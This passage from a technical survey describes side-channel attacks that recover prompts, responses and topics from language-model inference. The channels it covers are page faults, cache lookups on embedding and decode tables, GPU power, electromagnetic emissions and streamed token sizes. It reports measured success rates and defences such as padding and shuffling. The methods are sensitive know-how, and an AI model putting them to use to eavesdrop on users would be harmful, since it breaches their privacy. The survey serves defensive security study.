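Identifying one of 32,000 tokens takes about 15 bits. A neuron that is active half the time can supply one bit, but a neuron that is active 5% of the time supplies only about 0.29 bits. An attacker therefore has to monitor more neurons in a sparser model. OPT-6.7b, the sparsest of the five models, required at least 80 neurons, while 30 were enough for the others.

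When the attack monitored 100 neurons, the reconstructed prompts and responses had BLEU scores above 0.95 for every model and dataset tested. BLEU measures the overlap of word sequences, and 1 is a perfect match. The attack slowed the victim by 3.7% to 7.2%, while monitoring every neuron in the first layer slowed it by 33% to 114%. It also recovered prompts in the right order, because PowerInfer computes the down projection for a prompt's tokens one after another. By contrast, an observer of expert loads during prefill sees only totals for the whole prompt.

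With fewer neurons, the attack made mistakes in dates and month names. In one example "1984" became "2001", and in another "November" became "September". If several tokens share a pattern, the attacker's search picks the most probable one, which works well for ordinary words but badly for arbitrary facts.

The results also depend on how the operator runs the model. Two of the five models do not use ReLU, so the researchers made them sparse by setting the smaller half of their activations to zero. Otherwise, the software would read all the weights for every token. The researchers also tested a setup in which a graphics processor handles the most active half of the neurons, hiding them from the host. Three models remained fully readable, but the BLEU score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03.

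An operator can close the channel by reading all the weights, but this gives up the gain in speed. A defence with less overhead is to shuffle the neurons within the model file and encrypt it, so that the host does not know which page belongs to which neuron. But the shuffled order stays the same between requests, so an attacker who can send prompts could work it out. Oblivious RAM avoids this by moving data after each access and reading extra locations, so that the sequence of addresses does not depend on which data the program requested. Jo and colleagues call it more principled but say it has more overhead. It would hide which neurons were active but not how many, unless the software also padded the number of reads.

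### Looking up tokens in tables

Even a model that reads all its other weights starts with a lookup that depends on the text. Its embedding table has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model represents token t by row t. Multiplying the table by a vector with a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere would give the same result, but reading one row takes far less work.

AES software leaks through table lookups in a similar way, but several AES table entries share a cache line, the smallest block that a cache loads. An embedding row fills many cache lines, so an observer can identify the exact token.

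Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, exploited this on a personal computer running a local model. Their spy program needs no special privileges. It opens the model file for reading, and to save memory, the operating system gives the spy the same physical copy that the victim uses. The spy then applies Flush+Reload, the method that Yarom and Falkner used against RSA, to one address in each row. On a recent Intel processor, this initially produced 5.6 million false hits per second because the hardware loaded data in advance from every address in the spy's list. Storing the addresses as offsets from a base address solved the problem.

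During decoding, each new token passes through the embedding table before the model computes the next one. The hits therefore appear in order and at regular intervals, about 100 per second in one test. A gap twice the usual length suggests the spy missed a token, and an extra hit between two regular ones is probably false. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct the response from the recovered tokens and their timing.

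The prompt is harder to recover than the response, because prefill looks up all the prompt's tokens almost at once and in no reliable order, so an attacker can't distinguish "A chased B" from "B chased A". A second language model puts the words in order, using the reconstructed response as a guide.

On average, the recovered text differed from the original by 5.2% for responses and 17.3% for prompts, measured by the number of characters that would need changing. Long prompts were much harder to recover: for Google's Gemma2-9B, prompts averaging 13 tokens were 91% similar to the originals, while those averaging 183 tokens were only 34% similar. The paper still counts all of these long prompts as successes because its criterion is similarity of meaning. This criterion is reasonable if the attacker wants to know the subject of a prompt, but not if they need exact wording, such as that of a contract.

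In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) used the same kind of lookup to recover 80% to 90% of a random API key (a password that programs use) and 40% of English text from a single observation. The model's other computations quickly push embedding rows out of the cache, and a spy that monitors more tokens checks each one less often. The attack therefore works best when the secret uses a small, known set of tokens.

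These attacks require a shared copy of the embedding table in memory that the CPU can monitor. Gao and colleagues report that mainstream local software does the lookup on the CPU by default, even when a GPU runs the other layers. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) disagree about how common this is in *Detokenization Leaks*, noting that the table commonly stays on the GPU when the whole model fits there, which removes the leak. They add that Adiletta and Sunar relied on a non-default setting that lets the CPU and GPU share memory.

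A local program can protect itself by loading a private copy of the embedding table and excluding it from memory sharing, which uses more memory if several programs run the same model. It could also read the whole table for every token and keep only the row it needs. Llama 2's table holds 32,000 × 4,096 numbers, or 262 megabytes at two bytes each. Reading it would take about 5 milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for a desktop computer's memory. For a system that generates 100 tokens a second, this would increase the time per token by about half.

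### Turning tokens back into text

The attack by Weiss and colleagues works even if the entire model runs on a graphics processor. The model outputs token numbers, and the central processor looks up each number in a decode table to find the text. Each program has its own decode table, so a spy cannot use Flush+Reload on it, and Weiss and colleagues used Prime+Probe instead. The spy fills the cache with its own data, waits for the victim's lookup, and times how long its own data takes to load. Slow loads show which parts of the cache the victim used.

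The innermost cache in their tests has 64 sections, called sets. If each table entry takes E bytes and the table starts at the beginning of a page, the lookup of token r uses set

c = ⌊(r·E mod 4,096) / 64⌋.

For example, if E is 40, token 1,000 starts at byte 40,000. Dividing 40,000 by 4,096 leaves a remainder of 3,136, and 3,136 / 64 = 49, so the lookup uses set 49. Token 1,001 uses the same set. About 500 tokens map to each set in a vocabulary of 32,000, and about 2,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000. The set number provides at most 6 of the 15 or 17 bits needed to identify a token.

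Timing the measurement precisely makes this weak signal usable. The decode routine is in a shared software library, so the spy can use Flush+Reload on its code to detect when a lookup is about to happen. In a test with 1.2 million lookups, this detected 97.7% of them with no false alarms. On one computer, the best time to probe the cache was 8 microseconds after detection.

Even then, a classifier identified the right token from one measurement less than 1% of the time. Weiss and colleagues therefore grouped similar measurements into 64 symbols and trained a language model to translate sequences of symbols into text. To learn what the symbols mean, the attacker sends prompts to the same running program. About 250 requests to repeat chosen words were enough, and took six minutes. About 7,650 ordinary questions worked about as well and would look less suspicious, but took three hours.

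For general conversations, a language-model judge accepted 55% to 62% of the reconstructed opening segments from Phi-3-mini and 26% to 45% of those from Llama 3. The judge was lenient and accepted one reconstruction in which "Fibromyalgia and Chronic Fatigue Syndrome" had become "Cyanobacteria and fungi", presumably because the rest of the sentence still described symptoms. By a stricter measure of similarity in meaning, at most 45% of the opening segments were close to the original.

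Most of these tests combined separately recorded lookups with existing texts. In a live attack on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, the success rate for opening segments fell to 30%, from 62% in the comparable test. Success rates were also lower on a newer Intel processor, at 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3.

Restarting the program or shuffling the decode table makes the attacker's training data useless, but the attacker can collect more. The attacker's program has to run on the same processor core as the victim, which is possible because modern cores can run two programs at once. Turning this feature off blocks the attack but can reduce performance by 25% to 35%. The decode table is small, so reading all of it for each token would probably reduce performance less, although Weiss and colleagues did not test this.

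The tokenizer, which performs the reverse conversion at the start, also uses a table. Jo and colleagues note that other researchers have used its lookups to recover text from a confidential virtual machine. Their attack needs no copy of the model, but the attacker must be able to send the model prompts.

### Cutting images into patches

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Earlier ones resized every image to the same square, so the amount of computation did not depend on the image's shape. Some newer models preserve more detail by cutting the image into a grid that suits its proportions and adding a smaller copy of the whole image. An m × n grid produces m·n + 1 patches, so a portrait photo in a 1 × 2 grid becomes three patches and a square image in a 2 × 2 grid becomes five.

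In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) measured this timing difference in LLaVA-NeXT on a desktop processor. Three patches took about 48 seconds and five took about 110, with no overlap between the two groups. An unprivileged program can detect the difference by measuring how long the processor stays busy. The gap also appeared on an AMD processor and in Qwen2-VL, but not in LLaVA 1.5, which uses a fixed input size. Timing reveals only the number of patches, so it does not distinguish portrait from landscape images.

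Hadad and Guri also tried to use last-level cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from main memory, to infer what an image showed. For square images of equal size, random noise caused 16.9 billion misses on average, documents 17.6 billion and X-rays 17.9 billion. A classifier that combined cache misses with timing sorted images into four categories with 84% accuracy. Timing perfectly separated the two portrait categories from the two square ones, so random guessing within each shape would have been right half the time.

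The evidence about image content is weaker than the evidence about shape. All the images were synthetic, and the difference in cache misses disappeared on the AMD processor, which has a larger cache. Hadad and Guri suggest that the vision encoder uses more memory for detailed images. But an ordinary encoder performs the same multiplications on any image of a given size, so the difference may come from another step, such as decompressing the image file.

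Processing five patches for every image would fix the timing leak, but it would increase the time for a portrait image from 49 to 111 seconds, or by about 126%. A privacy mode could instead resize every image to one fixed patch, which is fast but loses detail. Linux can stop ordinary programs from reading the counters that record cache misses, which would block the measurements of image content but not the timing leak.

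### A compressed memory of the conversation

To limit the growth of the KV cache, hybrid models replace some attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the conversation into a state of fixed size. One common type updates a matrix S for each token as follows:

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

The vectors k and v are the token's key and value, I is the identity matrix, α controls how quickly old information fades, and β controls how strongly the new token overwrites it. If α and β are both 1 and k has length 1, the update deletes what S stored under k and writes v in its place. The model then reads the state by multiplying it by a query vector. The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-2B store 18 × 16 × 128 × 128 numbers (about 4.7 million), however long the conversation is.

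An operator can delete an old token's entry from a KV cache, but a recurrent state mixes many tokens in the same numbers. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much private information remains in that state. They gave Qwen3.5-2B invented histories that each contained one of four private conditions, then took 0.17% of the numbers in the state and reduced each to a value between 0 and 8. From these values, a classifier identified the condition of people it had not seen before with 84% accuracy in one run and 89% in another, compared with 25% for guessing.

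After 24 turns of unrelated conversation, the same method was still right 42% of the time. It scored 21% on control conversations in which the researchers had replaced the condition. The state also affected later answers. When the researchers moved the state from one conversation to another but left the KV cache in place, the model's scores shifted towards the donor conversation's answer in all 384 cases. This matters for side channels because hardware can reveal the state only if later computation depends on it.

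### From recurrent state to power consumption

Fu and colleagues tried to infer a person's age from a graphics processor's total power consumption. They used Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, which combines recurrent layers with a mixture of experts. The recurrent state influences the router, so the same new token can go to different experts in different conversations.

The attacker submits eight public tokens to a batch of 16 sessions. One session continues the victim's conversation, and the other 15 are identical copies of a public conversation, called the anchor. For each token, a layer uses six experts per session. If the victim's session uses four of the anchor's experts and two others, the software runs eight experts for the batch instead of six. A batch of anchors alone takes 40 layers × 8 tokens × 6 experts = 1,920 expert runs. In a validation test, the victim's session added between 209 and 465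 runs.

The additional work keeps power consumption high for longer. An attacker with an ordinary account on the host can read the whole device's power every 20 milliseconds, even if the victim runs in a separate partition. The attacker repeats the batch to make the delay measurable, then subtracts the time for a batch of only anchors. The average difference in the validation test was about 1.1 seconds. Repeating this with four anchors gives four numbers that describe how the victim's routing differs from known conversations, and a statistical model estimates an age from them.

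A victim's session normally differs from the anchor in its KV cache, its recurrent state and a short-term memory called the convolution state, any of which could affect routing. In the state-isolation experiment, Fu and colleagues therefore took only the recurrent state from the private history and used a common public text for the KV cache and convolution state. The new tokens were also the same, so any difference in routing between victims had to come from the recurrent state.

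The researchers tested 60 synthetic authors whose ages and comments came from an existing dataset. The average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age of the training group. Power readings from batches of anchors alone did no better than guessing the median. With exact knowledge of the routing, the error was still 7.6 years, so imprecise power measurements account for little of the error.

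In a more realistic test, the service kept each person's complete session, and one account both sent the requests and read the power. The error rose to 9.6 years, which is 1.7 years better than guessing the median but too small an improvement to infer much about an individual. This test also could not separate the recurrent state from the other parts of the session.

The attack's statistical model requires conversations from people whose ages the attacker knows. The attacker must also measure 24 such people in the same session as the victims to convert delays into differences in routing. The attacker then sends repeated requests for 320 seconds per victim. The hardest requirement to meet is permission to continue the victim's conversation, which the test service granted but a well-designed service would normally refuse.

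Fu and colleagues recommend protecting a saved recurrent state as carefully as the prompt that produced it, and either clearing it between sessions or recomputing it from the necessary history. They also advise cloud operators to treat whole-device power readings as private customer data. Nvidia gave similar advice after Chaudhuri and colleagues used such readings to recognise models. Taking readings less often might not prevent this attack, because the delay involved lasts about a second and the attacker can repeat the measurement.

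### Measurements next to the device

Fu and colleagues also programmed a chip to read a recurrent state on a fixed schedule, so that it always performed the same operations in the same order. They varied only the state and recorded the chip's power consumption. From these measurements, they identified the private condition of 49 out of 64 new people and a secret word for 42, where guessing among four options would get 16 right on average.

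This resembles differential power analysis of a cipher, and constant-time code does not prevent it. However, the conditions made the signal easier to isolate. The chip ran at only 10 megahertz, did one multiplication at a time and repeated each part of the calculation 64 times, and the researchers averaged 25 recordings. A commercial accelerator performs thousands of multiplications at once, which would make the signal much harder to isolate.

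*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* describes a test on a complete language model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, running on a Raspberry Pi 5. The researchers held a small magnetic probe against the underside of the circuit board, beneath the processor. They targeted the last step of decoding, which multiplies a vector of 2,048 numbers by a matrix to score each of the 128,256 possible tokens. This step performs the same operations for every token, but on a different vector.

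The researchers took about 2,400 measurements for each of 50 words, most of them related to health. They converted each measurement into an image of its frequencies over time, and an image classifier identified the word with 97.2% accuracy. Networks that used the raw measurements were right only 5% to 7% of the time.

A second method estimates the vector itself and multiplies it by the model's published matrix, so it can in principle recover any token. Choosing from the whole vocabulary, it identified 94.3% of the words it had trained on. For 25 new words, it ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of tests but never in the top five. An attacker could often learn the subject of a response this way, but not its exact wording.

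The vector also depends on the prompt, and the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from it. This model recovered the key word in 88.7% of tests. But every prompt was an instruction to say "hello" followed by one word, so the result is weak evidence about longer or more varied prompts. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal to mark the start of the calculation. They expect an attacker could instead find the start by recognising patterns in the recordings.

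They suggest metal shielding, a random order of operations or masking, but tested none of them. Masking is the same idea as Kocher's blinding. The last step is linear, so a program could add a random vector r to the vector h, compute W(h + r) and Wr separately, and subtract the second from the first to get Wh. This would double the computation in that step, and rounding would make the result slightly inexact.

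### Access compared

The attacks differ greatly in how much control they require over the victim's computer.

| Channel | Attacker's position | Access to the victim's system | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons (Jo and colleagues) | Controls the host | Page faults and disk requests | Copy of the base model |
| Embedding table (Gao and colleagues) | Program on the same computer | Shared model file, with lookups on the central processor | Layout of the model file |
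| Embedding table (Adiletta and Sunar) | Program on the same computer | Memory shared between the two processors | List of tokens to monitor |
| Decode table (Weiss and colleagues) | Program on the same processor core | Shared software library | About 250 prompts to the same running program |
| Image patches (Hadad and Guri) | Program on the same computer | Processor load, plus cache counters for image content | Reference measurements |
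| Routing and power (Fu and colleagues) | Account on the same host | Whole-device power and permission to continue the victim's session | Known conversations and calibration in the same session |
| Fixed-schedule read (Fu and colleagues) | Next to the device | Many repeated power measurements | Measurements from known histories |
| Electromagnetic radiation (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*) | Next to the device | Probe close to the processor | Up to about 2,000 recordings per word |

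People often run models on their own computers to keep their data private. Five of these attacks apply to that case if somebody installs a malicious program or gets close to the device. But a malicious program may have an easier way to get that data. Hadad and Guri's attacker, for instance, runs under the victim's own account, and many desktop systems let programs under the same account read each other's files. On those systems, it could open the user's photos or saved conversations directly.

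Side channels matter more if the operating system confines each program to its own files, but that restriction would probably also block access to the model file that Gao and colleagues' spy needs. The attack on the decode table requires less access, because a desktop assistant or editor plugin may already be allowed to send prompts to the local model and can usually access common software libraries.

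## Streaming responses token by token

Streaming exposes the size and timing of each encrypted message to anyone who can record the user's network traffic, such as the owner of a Wi-Fi router, an internet provider or a government. Most of the hardware attacks, by contrast, required a program on the victim's machine or a probe beside it.

Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, which normally uses ciphers that add only a small, constant number of bytes to a text. The size of an answer sent in one message therefore reveals little more than the answer's length. A streaming service may send a separate message for each token, so the sizes reveal the length of every token in order. Compression attacks such as CRIME also use message sizes, but they require the attacker to insert guesses into the victim's traffic.

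Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a blog post from March 2024, gives an example where a user asks a model about Portugal. The first packet is 95 bytes and carries the token "Port", and the second is 93 bytes and carries "ug". Since 95 − 4 and 93 − 2 both equal 91, each packet has a fixed envelope of 91 bytes. A later packet of 100 bytes must therefore carry nine characters, which could be "southern" with the space before it.

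Some services, including ChatGPT at the time, sent the whole text so far with every new token. An eavesdropper could then find the length of each new token by subtracting the previous message's size from the current one's. For instance, messages of 310, 315 and 323 bytes would mean that the last two tokens had five and eight characters.

### Turning lengths back into text

Many sentences fit the same word lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing words are a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so at least 796,400 sentences fit. The paper was the first to show that a language model could often identify the right sentence, or one close to it.

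The attack first divides the sequence of token lengths into rough sentences, using one-character tokens as the boundaries. These tokens are nearly always punctuation marks, because a token that starts a word usually includes the space before it. A language model trained to translate lengths into English then reconstructs the first segment, and a second model reconstructs each later segment using the previous one as context. Each model generates several candidates, and the attack keeps the most probable one.

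For example, "I need more details about your rash." has the token lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1. The published example of the attack reconstructs it as "I need some details about your rash", which fits because "more" and "some" are equally long.

The attack's models were trained on more than half a million chatbot responses. Chatbots reuse stock phrases, especially in their opening sentences, which greatly helped the attack. A version trained on ordinary web text inferred the topic of only 5% of first segments.

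In the March 2024 preprint, Weiss and colleagues reported that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. In the version published that August, they gave 27% and 53%, and their detailed results show that these figures cover only the first segment of each response. For whole responses, the attack accurately reconstructed 9% and inferred the topic of 38%.

The test for a correct topic was also lenient. The researchers counted a reconstruction as a success if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original's, a threshold they based on a survey of 100 people. One reconstruction passed even though it changed a sentence about alcohol's effect on "liver function" into one about its effect on "sleep patterns".

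On recorded traffic, the attack succeeded on 38% of first segments from ChatGPT in a browser. It succeeded on 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, although the attack's models had trained only on another company's responses. At busy times, when the services sometimes merged tokens, the success rate fell to 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Copilot. OpenAI's programming interface (API), which lets other software use its models, sent tokens in pairs, and the success rate there was 18%.

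The success rate also fell from 53% to 28% for topics missing from the training data. This may explain why Cloudflare could reproduce the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. Cloudflare also pointed out that eavesdroppers cannot check a reconstruction against the real text, so they cannot easily tell a near-perfect sentence from an invented one.

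### Recognising a topic

An eavesdropper may need only the topic of a conversation, not its text. For example, a government that wants to find people who ask about a banned subject only has to separate conversations about that subject from all others. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested this kind of sorting on 28 models from major providers.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic, wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model, and sent each version to every model 100 times. For background traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They inserted extra spaces at random so that no two requests were identical, which prevented caches from affecting the timing. For each response, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages and the intervals between them.

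They then trained three kinds of classifier on these recordings and tested them on 20 unseen versions of the question. They scored each classifier by its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and its recall, the share of on-topic conversations that it flags. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

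The best classifier scored 98% or more for 13 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone.

### One conversation in 10,000

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected a precision of 100% at a recall of 20%, meaning that the attacker would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of these models, they projected the same precision at a recall of 50%.

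These projections rest on a small number of background questions. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision drops from 100% at a recall of 20% to 10.5% at a recall of 50%. By Bayes' rule, a false-positive rate of one in 2,343 gives exactly this result:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) = 10.5%

The drop probably comes from one false alarm in the test set, since 2,343 is a fifth of the 11,716 background questions. A precision of 100% would then mean no false alarms among about 2,300 questions, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13%. At that rate, the precision at 20% recall would be only 1.5%, so the real value could lie anywhere between 1.5% and 100%.

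Microsoft wrote in its announcement that an internet provider could "reliably identify" people who ask about a sensitive topic, but added that the precision figures were projections. The experiment shows that the topic leaks, but does not establish whether an attacker could find a rare conversation among millions. The background questions covered a wide range of subjects, so few can have resembled the target as closely as a question about tax evasion would.

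An attacker could also get more accurate results than the experiment did. On a larger set of 121,111 recordings from GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving as they received more training data. An attacker who watches one user for weeks can also combine evidence from several conversations.

### Why the topic survives grouping

Sending several tokens in one message hides their individual lengths. If the eight tokens of the sentence about the rash are sent in groups of four, an observer sees only the sizes 19 and 17, which fit far more sentences than the original eight lengths do. This badly weakens an attack that has to recover the exact words.

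A topic classifier only has to distinguish typical answers to one question from other answers. A model tends to answer the same question with similar phrasing, format and length, so the sizes of its token groups also follow a similar pattern. A 300-token answer sent in groups of five still gives the eavesdropper 60 sizes and 60 arrival times. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time, one classifier scored 80% with sizes or timing alone and 91% with both.

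| Model | Estimated tokens per message | Best score | Projected precision at 5% recall | Projected precision at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.0 | 77.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Models that sent tokens in larger groups generally leaked less, but Nova Pro leaked the least of these five while sending one token at a time. Something else about a model or its serving software must therefore also affect leakage.

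### Padding, grouping and dummy messages

McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences. The table gives their results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was very vulnerable and the defences helped it less than they helped other models.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data in each message |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears later and in larger pieces |
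| Dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Random padding adds a string of random length to every message. Cloudflare puts it in an extra field called "p", which existing programs ignore, so customers don't need to change their software. If the string is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 36 characters, it adds 18 bytes on average, or about a fifth of a 95-byte packet. The standard deviation of its length is nearly 11 characters, which is longer than most tokens.

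Random padding hides single tokens well, but the noise partly averages out over a long response. Padding also leaves the number and timing of messages unchanged, so an eavesdropper can still tell a 100-token answer from a 300-token one.

McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, even with a score of 92.9%. Their main experiment supports this, because no model with a score below 94% had a projected precision above 4% when the attacker aimed to find a tenth of the rare conversations. The size of the improvement from padding is less certain. In the main experiment, the same type of classifier had scored 91.3% on the same model without padding, so the score differed more between the two rounds of data collection than it did with and without padding.

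Sending tokens in groups saves bandwidth but delays the text. At 50 tokens a second, the first token in a group of five is held for 80 milliseconds until the last is ready. McDonald and Bar Or simulated grouping by merging recorded messages, and groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried.

Dummy messages cause no delay, because the real tokens still leave as soon as they are ready. Their effect varied widely, lowering the score based on sizes from 90% to 72% for xAI's Grok 3 mini but leaving it at about 81% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

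A service could remove the leak from individual tokens by sending the whole answer at once. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait six seconds for a 300-token answer, and the total size would still reveal the answer's length. Noninterference would require every answer to look the same from outside, so the service would have to send messages of one size at a fixed rate for a fixed time. As with constant-time code, every case would then take as long as the longest one.

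### What providers changed

Weiss and colleagues found the leak in products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but not in Google's Bard or GitHub Copilot. They wrote to the affected companies in early 2024. Most fixed their systems within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not replied after six weeks. Cloudflare padded the streams from models it hosts and from other providers' models that pass through its gateway.

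These changes did not cover every product. When McDonald and Bar Or reported their attack in June 2025, several large providers were still sending unpadded single tokens through their APIs. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral used one called "p". Other providers declined to act or did not answer. All the results for the 28 models predate these fixes, and the padding test in the table used Microsoft's service.

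In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the protection in different products. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own chatbots grouped and padded their messages, so an eavesdropper saw only packets of several thousand bytes. DeepSeek's chatbot had no such protection. The APIs mostly relied on sending messages in small groups.

Chatbots that other companies build on these APIs can undo the protection. The company's server receives a grouped or padded stream, unpacks it, and forwards the text to the user's browser through a standard web framework, which sends one token at a time. The provider's protection covers only the connection between the two companies' servers, but an eavesdropper near the user watches the connection to the browser.

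Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to choose between ten topics. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

| Service | Text in each message | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | One token | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4o's API | Usually two tokens | 73% | 81% |
| Another company's chatbot using GPT | One token | 92% | 89% |

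For some services, the classifier also used the number of tokens in each burst, which varies when a model generates several tokens in one step. The researchers did not attack the padded chatbots. Their measurements of GPT-4o's API show no padding, so those measurements presumably predate OpenAI's change in August 2025.

They also tried to recover whole conversations. Their attack finds recorded conversations with similar traffic, has a language model write a response that fits the observed lengths, and then asks a second model to guess the prompt. The researchers send the guess to the service and compare the resulting traffic with the victim's.

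They report an average success rate of 95%, but they required a similarity of only 50%. All the prompts in the medical test followed one template, so the recorded conversations that the attack started from already had a similarity in meaning of 0.86 for responses and 0.94 for prompts. Copying these conversations would have been enough to pass.

The legal test gives a better idea of what the traffic added. The character-level similarity between the recovered and original responses rose from 0.42 to 0.90 for DeepSeek's chatbot, but reached only 0.49 for GPT-4o's API. For prompts, the similarity in meaning rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58, so the attack recovered much less of users' prompts than of the chatbot's answers.

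### Identifying models and agents

Traffic also reveals which model produced a response. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 responses from ten open models on their own server. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, and with 92% accuracy when there were 20 candidates. It could also distinguish two versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that differed only in their later training. The signal therefore comes from how a model writes as well as from its size and speed.

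The same recordings give an independent test of topic leakage. With the model fixed, a classifier sorted responses to new prompts into six categories, such as code generation and summarisation, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. It most often confused code with mathematics. Each category had only ten prompts, so this is weaker evidence about the range of questions real users ask. The experiment also used unpadded streams.

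An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web search. It produces more distinctive traffic than a chatbot because each tool has its own delays and output. For example, an agent that draws an image sends a short description, pauses, and then sends a large file. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) recorded the encrypted traffic between users and agents. Its classifier sorted this traffic into five types of activity with 94% accuracy and told 50 agents apart with an F1 score of 0.87.

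The choice of agents can reveal something about the user, since a doctor and a programmer need different ones. Zhang, Deng and colleagues simulated users from 551 occupations in which language models are especially useful, and tried to place each user in one of 12 occupational groups. The correct group was among their top three guesses 74% of the time. That figure fell to 59% when they included all 923 occupations in their data. It was 69% in a study of 49 real people, but that study relied on which agents the participants preferred to use.

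Agents that work together leak their task through the order and timing of their requests. Pouryousef and colleagues ran teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing and contract analysis. A classifier identified the task with about 85% accuracy. With traffic from just one agent, its accuracy was 67% when the agents communicated directly and 78% when a central planner coordinated them.

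When the researchers removed every measurement that depended on message size, accuracy fell to between 54% and 59%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The attack would probably be about this accurate if padding hid sizes perfectly. To hide the remaining information, an operator would also have to disguise the pauses while agents wait for their tools. Accuracy also fell, to 52%, when a classifier trained on one arrangement of agents was tested on the other.

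Some researchers want to use this leak for oversight. *ANT* (2026) provides a dataset that pairs agents' network traffic with the steps the agents were taking, so that organisations can check what agents do without reading users' messages. Websites can also identify visiting agents, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes, but because they are one end of the connection, they can examine request headers and behaviour on the page as well as traffic.

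An employer usually controls the computers that unauthorised agents run on, so it may not need to analyse traffic patterns to find the agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) suggests the simpler rule of flagging any program that looks up the address of a language model service and then opens a command shell.

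## Speculative decoding and other generation with variable work

Padding every token to the same size hides word lengths, but an eavesdropper may still be able to count the tokens in each message. This count varies on many servers because they produce several tokens per step when the text is predictable and only one when it is not. Other methods save work by stopping a calculation early on easy inputs. Even without these methods, a server takes longer to write a longer response.

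### Drafting tokens and checking them

Speculative decoding works because a model can check several tokens in about the time it needs to generate one. As in batching, one read of the parameters from memory serves all of them. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes the method as a repeated round:

1. A small, fast draft model generates a few tokens, one at a time.
2. The main model checks all of them in a single pass.
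3. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that fails the check.
4. The main model supplies the next token itself, so each round yields the accepted tokens plus one.

Suppose the draft model generates four tokens per round and the response is "You should see a doctor if Xochitl has a high fever." The tokenizer splits the unusual name into "X", "och" and "itl".

| Round | Drafted tokens | Kept | Added by the main model | Tokens produced |
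|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You, should, see, a | All four | doctor | 5 |
| 2 | if, your, symptoms, get | if | X | 2 |
| 3 | avier, has, a, fever | None | och | 1 |
| 4 | i, has, a, fever | None | itl | 1 |
| 5 | has, a, high, fever | All four | The full stop | 5 |

If the server sends each round's tokens as soon as they are ready, an observer sees the counts 5, 2, 1, 1, 5. If "Alice", a single token, replaced "Xochitl", the counts would be 5, 2, 5. The counts show where the text became hard to predict, though not the name itself, and a long response produces dozens or hundreds of them.

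When the software picks tokens at random, the check in step 3 must not change the main model's probabilities. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the main model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). The chance of acceptance at that position is then 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions. The counts therefore roughly measure how closely the small draft model's predictions match the large main model's on this text.

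The number of tokens generated per round varies enough to notice. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the average as (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) when each of γ drafted tokens has the same chance α of acceptance. With four drafted tokens, the average is 4.1 when α is 90% and 1.4 when α is 30%.

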